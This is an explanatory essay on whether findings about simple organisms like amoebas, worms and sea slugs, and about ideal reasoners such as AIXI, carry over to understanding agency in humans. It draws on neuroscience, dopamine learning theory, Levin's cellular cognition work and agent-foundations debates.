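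A third participant defended the tokens with another comparison, arguing that nobody who fully understands an elevator could still find ropes and pulleys mysterious, and that studying ropes and pulleys was a step toward elevators. The first claim goes from understanding the complex thing to understanding the simple one, which is the wrong direction for the argument. It also isn't true of every elevator, because a hydraulic one can lift its car with a piston and no ropes. The second claim is better, because people did build elevators out of parts they had understood separately, although they also needed brakes and controls that they couldn't have learned about by studying pulleys.

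The same participant hoped to learn about humans from what amoebas lack. The objector agreed and thought this was the main benefit of studying amoebas, since they don't learn from imagined alternatives or draw logical inferences. But amoebas also have no neurons, language or childhood, so the comparison can't show which of these matters for planning.

A comparison is more informative when the things compared differ in fewer ways. In 1953, surgeons removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, from Henry Molaison, a man with severe epilepsy. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he could still learn to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved from day to day without remembering that he had practised. Comparing him with other people showed that these two kinds of memory depend on different parts of the brain, which a comparison with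 an amoeba could not have shown.

### Three reasons to expect the same result

A finding about one system can apply to another for at least three reasons. Both systems may have inherited the same part from an ancestor (*common descent*). Both may face the same problem, one that few methods solve (*common problem*). Or the same equations may describe both, whatever their history or purpose (*common mathematics*).

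| Reason | Thermometer and amoeba | Amoeba and human | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common descent | none | yes | details of inherited parts |
| Common problem | measuring something | measuring, finding food, avoiding harm | a similar kind of solution |
| Common mathematics | the lag of a sensor | wherever the same equations fit | whatever follows from the equations |

The commenter was therefore not quite right that a thermometer can't help with amoebas. Suppose an amoeba has N receptors for some chemical, of which B are occupied, and the chemical's concentration is c. Molecules attach to free receptors at a rate k₁c and leave occupied ones at a rate k₂, so:

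dB/dt = k₁c(N − B) − k₂B = (B* − B)/τ

B* is the number of occupied receptors when molecules attach and detach at the same rate, and τ = 1/(k₁c + k₂). The equation has the same form as the thermometer's, with the number of occupied receptors in place of the reading. If a molecule stays attached for two seconds on average and half the receptors are occupied at balance, τ is one second. If a higher concentration keeps 90% occupied, τ is 0.2 seconds. Like a thermometer, the amoeba's sensor lags behind changes in its surroundings, but it responds faster as the concentration rises. The equation doesn't describe what the amoeba does with the information.

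Game theory offers a similar case with a clearer link to agency. Suppose animals compete for food worth 2 units, and the loser of a fight loses 4. Some always fight for the food, while others give way to fighters and share with each other. If half the population are fighters, each kind gains 0.5 units on average per meeting, so neither spreads at the other's expense. People could reach this equilibrium by calculating, and bacteria could reach it without reasoning, because the better-fed strain divides more often. *taxonomy of agents* explains that the mathematics still works when agents only react in simple ways and copy whatever succeeds.

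### Nerve impulses and sea slugs

Common descent has its best results in neuroscience. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse using the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre up to about a millimetre wide. This was wide enough to take a wire, so they could use a feedback circuit to hold the voltage across the membrane at a set point. The current that the circuit had to supply showed how much current the membrane was letting through. They summed up their measurements in an equation:

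C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current supplied from outside. The other terms are the currents of sodium, potassium and everything else that leaks through. Each g is the maximum conductance for its current, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the membrane's gates are open. A rise in voltage opens the sodium gates, which lets in sodium and raises the voltage further. Then the sodium gates shut, the slower potassium gates open, and the voltage falls again.

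Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the equation to a membrane held at fixed voltages, then used it to calculate how fast an impulse should travel. They got 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

Human neurons have sodium and potassium channels related to the squid's, and researchers describe them with equations of the same form. Measurements from the squid apply less well to mammals. In the squid, the sodium and potassium currents overlap so much that an impulse moves about four times the minimum amount of sodium. Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009) found that nerve fibres in the rat's hippocampus use only about 1.3 times the minimum. Using the squid's figure to calculate the energy use of a mammal's brain would therefore give too high an estimate.

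Eric Kandel and his colleagues studied memory in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which has about 20,000 neurons. The slug pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, and pulls it in harder after an electric shock to the tail. The shock causes other neurons to release serotonin onto the siphon's sensory neurons, which raises cyclic AMP inside them. This activates an enzyme that closes some potassium channels, so each impulse lasts longer and passes on a stronger signal. After repeated shocks, the enzyme also reaches the nucleus of each sensory neuron and acts through a protein called CREB to make the neuron grow new connections.

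In 1994, Bourtchuladze and colleagues tested mice that lacked the main forms of CREB. The mice remembered a shock normally after half an hour but poorly a day later, so research on the slug had identified part of how mammals store long-term memories. It did not explain how a person recalls a wedding, because that depends on the hippocampus, which slugs lack.

Cyclic AMP carries signals within cells in the slug, but between cells in starving *Dictyostelium* amoebas. Common descent is a good reason to look for the same parts in different species, but experiments have to show what those parts do in each.

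### A worm with every neuron mapped

A simple nervous system can still be hard to explain. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, with about 7,000 connections between them, according to *From small brains to smart machines*. Biologists have had a nearly complete map of these connections for decades, but they still have not explained the worm. Sydney Brenner, who started the research on it, later imagined maps that would combine its molecules, anatomy and activity. *CeDNe*, which presents software for this purpose, reports that the data now exist but that researchers have lacked a framework to combine them.

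Randi and colleagues (2023) tested how well the worm's wiring predicts signalling between its neurons. They activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. The data set used in *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) covers 188 neurons in the head and 23,264 pairs of a stimulated neuron and a potential responder, about two-thirds of the possible pairs. The signals did not spread as the wiring predicts, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells outside the mapped connections.

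The wiring map predicts some things much better than others. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes the relation between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved, but reports that structure is a good guide to function in some circuits, especially those for locomotion. It also reports that inhibiting several highly connected neurons disrupts the coordination of activity across the brain. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, researchers simulated a core group of the worm's neurons. The neurons for crawling forward settled at higher activity than those for reversing, even without any stimulus, so the simulated network has a built-in bias toward going forward.

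Researchers have also mapped the adult fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) ran this wiring without fitting it to any behaviour, and connected it to a body so that its movements changed what it sensed next. A pathway carried signals if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input. The failures arose because the map leaves out an electrical connection between neurons and the activity that neurons have before any stimulus arrives.

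The same paper mentions an earlier model of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. That model reproduced the fly's internal compass over a wide range of settings. Similarly, adaptation in *E. coli* stays nearly exact when the amount of an enzyme changes. A diagram of the parts and their connections is probably most informative when the system works the same way across many connection strengths. When the result depends on exact strengths, even a complete map of a tiny nervous system is not enough to determine it.

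Simple creatures can be hard to explain, which is a problem for starting with them on the ground that they are easy. The worm C. elegans is hard to explain even though it has only about 300 neurons. An amoeba has no neurons, but it has thousands of kinds of molecules that affect one another, and nobody has a complete map of these interactions.

### A theory that came from learning machines

The study of dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal, took a different route. In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from the gap between the reward they expect and the reward they get. Computer scientists, especially Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, extended this idea to programs that have to predict rewards some time ahead. In their version, called temporal-difference learning, the error at each moment is:

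δ = reward now + value of the next situation − value of the present situation

"Value" means the reward the animal still expects. The full rule also gives less weight to later rewards, which this example ignores. A light comes on at unpredictable times, and a drop of juice worth 1 follows two seconds later. At first the animal expects nothing, so all values are zero and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After many repetitions, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, which produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

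| Moment | Before learning | After learning | After learning, without juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| The juice is due | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz had been recording dopamine neurons in monkeys, and the neurons' firing matched the pattern in the table. At first they fired when the juice came. Later they fired at the signal instead, and when none came, their firing rate dropped below normal at the moment the juice was due. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) pointed out the match in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*.

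The theory also implies that once a tone predicts the juice perfectly, an animal should learn nothing about a light added to the tone, because there is no error left to learn from. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) put rats in this situation but artificially activated their dopamine neurons when the reward came, and the rats learned about the added signal. This is better evidence than a match between two curves, because the experimenters supplied the missing error and the predicted learning followed.

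Recordings from patients having brain surgery for Parkinson's disease have shown a similar pattern in people. Neurons in a dopamine-producing area fired more after unexpected wins in a card game than after unexpected losses. The details are still disputed. Jeong and colleagues (2022) reported experiments in mice that they think fit a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its likely cause. Both rules came from thinking about how a learner could predict things, not from research on amoebas.

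A program and a monkey have no common ancestor, so the step from programs to monkeys relied on a shared problem and its mathematics, while the step from monkeys to humans relied mostly on common descent. Rescorla and Wagner's rule is some evidence against the objector in the LessWrong discussion, because it came from experiments on animals simpler than humans. But those animals were mainly rats and rabbits, which have dopamine neurons and can learn what a light predicts.

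### From cells to minds

In *Cognition all the way down* (2020), the developmental biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case for continuity between single cells and people. They argue that biologists have been too cautious about treating cells as agents with goals. They compare this caution with behaviourism, in which psychologists studied behaviour without mentioning beliefs or hopes and so, in Levin and Dennett's view, failed to see what the behaviour was about. They add that engineers have had a practical, non-mystical science of goal-directed mechanisms since the cybernetics of the 1940s.

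Levin and Dennett favour a continuum of agency and reject "a simplistic essentialism where humans have 'real' goals" and other things only seem to (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). The blog post *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) notes that they don't claim cells are conscious, and they call cells "idiot savants" with no insight into their own talents. *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020) summarises their practical argument that people who want to grow organs for transplants will fail if they try to control every cell, and would do better to work with what cells already do by themselves.

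Experiments from Levin's laboratory somewhat support this argument. When his group moved the eyes, jaws and nostrils of tadpoles into the wrong places, most of these organs moved along unusual paths to roughly their normal positions as the tadpoles became frogs. This is a counterexample to a claim made in a LessWrong argument about whether agency has a core theory. A commenter there said that embryos, unlike minds, don't correct course after a disruption.

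In another experiment, the researchers cut flatworms into pieces and briefly blocked the electrical connections between their cells. Some of the pieces grew a head at each end. Weeks later, the researchers cut these two-headed worms again, this time in plain water, and the worms regrew both heads. The short treatment had changed the form the body returns to, much as turning a dial changes a thermostat's set point.

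These results show that tissues correct errors and that an experimenter can change the tissues' target, but not that a person's plans work in the same way. Dennett himself had earlier held that we can learn very little about the inside of a complex system from the inside of a simple one. That view is compatible with a continuum, because complex systems can have features that simpler ones on the same continuum lack.

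In his later work, Levin treats how much agency a system has as a question for experiments. According to *Some predictions about the evolution and qualities of AI*, his rule is to use whichever description gives the most efficient prediction and control. Scientific American reports that he sees the difference between clumps of cells and brains as one of degree, and that he suspects cognition began when cells started to cooperate in building bodies. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson (2025) discuss why many abilities of cells seem unlike those of machines, even though biochemical and electrical events implement the cells' abilities.

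*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) defines biological intelligence as efficiency in searching a space of problems. Something that wanders at random along a line needs 10,000 steps on average to get 100 steps from where it started, whereas something that heads straight there needs 100. An amoeba that follows a gradient would therefore score well compared with random wandering, but so would a ball that rolls into a valley or a thermometer that reaches the temperature of its room. To distinguish searching from falling, the measure has to be combined with another test, such as whether the system can find a new route when the old one stops working.

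Critics object to the words as well as the measures. The philosopher Fred Adams argued in *Cognition Wars* (2018) that bacteria and plants process information but have no concepts or beliefs, and that cognition requires more than processing information. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, quoted in Quanta Magazine (2026), defines agency as the capacity to act for one's own reasons. An amoeba might meet this definition if food counts as a reason to move, but it can't consider that reason and reject it, as a person on a diet can.

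In the John Templeton Foundation's *Can cells think*, Levin was asked whether talk of cognition in cells is a metaphor. He answered that everything scientists do is a metaphor in a strong sense, and that a good metaphor leads to new experiments. That standard is reasonable for choosing what to try next in a laboratory, but too weak to justify applying findings about cells to people. Picturing the atom as a small solar system led physicists to good experiments, but nobody could have used an atom to predict an eclipse. A finding about one system applies to another only if the two share a part, a problem or an equation, and researchers have to check this for each finding.

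### Starting from ideal reasoners

Researchers have disagreed about the same thing in agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. One participant in the 2022 discussion described the institute's approach as starting with perfect reasoners and shrinking them until they fit into the universe. The usual starting point is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can produce, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

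No computer can run AIXI, because it has to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Hutter also described a limited version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Even with a limit of 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, this version has more than 10³⁰ programs to consider at each step. *We are confused about agency* adds that approximations to AIXI become hard to understand as they run, so someone with a good theory of how the agent was built may still not know what it has learned.

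Another problem concerns the boundary between an agent and its environment. AIXI exchanges inputs and outputs with its environment, but its calculations take place outside that environment, so it can't account for the possibility that something will break its computer. An amoeba, by contrast, has to keep itself in one piece from the start. The researcher who writes as clem says that someone who starts from nature has to explain both how an individual becomes separate from its surroundings and why it is rational. Someone who starts from rationality assumes that the individual is rational, and often that it is separate too.

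Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, is clem's example. It starts from the requirement that no set of bets should be guaranteed to beat a good reasoner. If somebody pays 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60 pence for one worth £1 if it doesn't, they lose 20 pence whatever the weather. The theory shows how to construct a reasoner that can't be exploited without limit in this way. It doesn't explain how anything in nature came to meet the requirement.

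### Starting from living things

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, prefers to study real agents as a way to understand ideal ones. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he says that real agents approach the ideal as a limit, with humans closer to it than *E. coli* and both much closer than a rock. If a real agent doesn't fit the mathematics of ideal agents, he takes that as a hint that the mathematics is wrong.

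His example is a financial market. Wentworth found that even an ideal market need not have a utility function, although markets are very hard to exploit and certain theorems seem to show that anything nobody can exploit must act as if it maximised expected utility. Those theorems assume that history doesn't matter, but a market's prices can depend on past trades. Suppose a market has two traders and equal numbers of Apple and Google shares. One trader always keeps three-quarters of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and the other does the opposite. If they are equally rich, the two shares have the same price. If earlier trades have left the Apple enthusiast with five-sixths of the wealth, two-thirds of all the money is in Apple, and one Apple share is worth two Google shares. The market holds the same shares in both cases, so no single ranking of its total holdings can explain both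 prices.

The market exposed an assumption that was easy to miss on paper, which is a good reason to look at real systems. The claim about a limit is less convincing. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated in 1977 that *E. coli* measures chemical concentrations nearly as well as physics allows for something of its size, while people make elementary mistakes with simple bets. Which is closer to the ideal depends on the task, and perhaps there isn't one ideal.

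Wentworth complains that biologists speak of a bacterium's goals and its model of the world, but their equations contain only concentrations and reaction rates. Nobody knows a general way to get from the equations to the goals. Integral feedback connects the two for adaptation in *E. coli*, which is only a small part of how the bacterium searches for food, and finding that connection took decades of experiments and a theory from engineering.

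The participant in the 2022 discussion said that working up from simple systems may only teach us a lot of irrelevant details about amoebas. Deciding what to look at requires some idea of agency beforehand. Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2023), planned a series of essays called *From Atoms To Agents* but then noted that it "never came together", though video lectures cover most of the material.

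*Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature*, a second-hand account of those lectures, sorts things into tools, simple agents with one fixed goal, and complex agents that trade off several goals. Thermostats and bacteria are simple agents, and people and cats are complex ones. A thermometer would be a tool, like a spoon. The account acknowledges that it can't explain how the goals of simple parts combine into the goals of the whole, and gives the example that nothing about white blood cells suggests a person would want to read a good book.

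People also disagree about whether this kind of theory needs experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Alex_Altair (2025) writes that he finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work, because powerful agents don't exist yet and people still need to understand the facts they already have. He compares the field with computer science, where people needed little data to work out what can be computed. A commenter answered that humans and present AI models can both be tested, and that a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about anything more powerful. Another replied that Turing machines and Einstein's relativity both came from abstract thought.

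The history of dopamine research supports the commenter who wanted tests. The equation for prediction errors came first, but many other learning rules were possible. Recordings from monkeys and experiments on rats gave researchers a reason to take this one seriously as an account of brains. Integral feedback in bacteria has a similar history. Both theories were abstract, but precise enough that experiments could show them to be wrong about a particular animal or cell.

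Amoebas may be most useful for the problem that the account of Wentworth's lectures leaves open. Starving *Dictyostelium* cells gather into a slug that crawls toward light and warmth. The slug then turns into a stalk with spores on top, and the stalk cells, about a fifth of the total, die. When two strains mix, one sometimes contributes less than its share to the stalk and more to the spores. Biologists can separate the cells, change their genes, mix the strains in any proportion and watch which way the slug goes, but they can't do that with the parts of a person.
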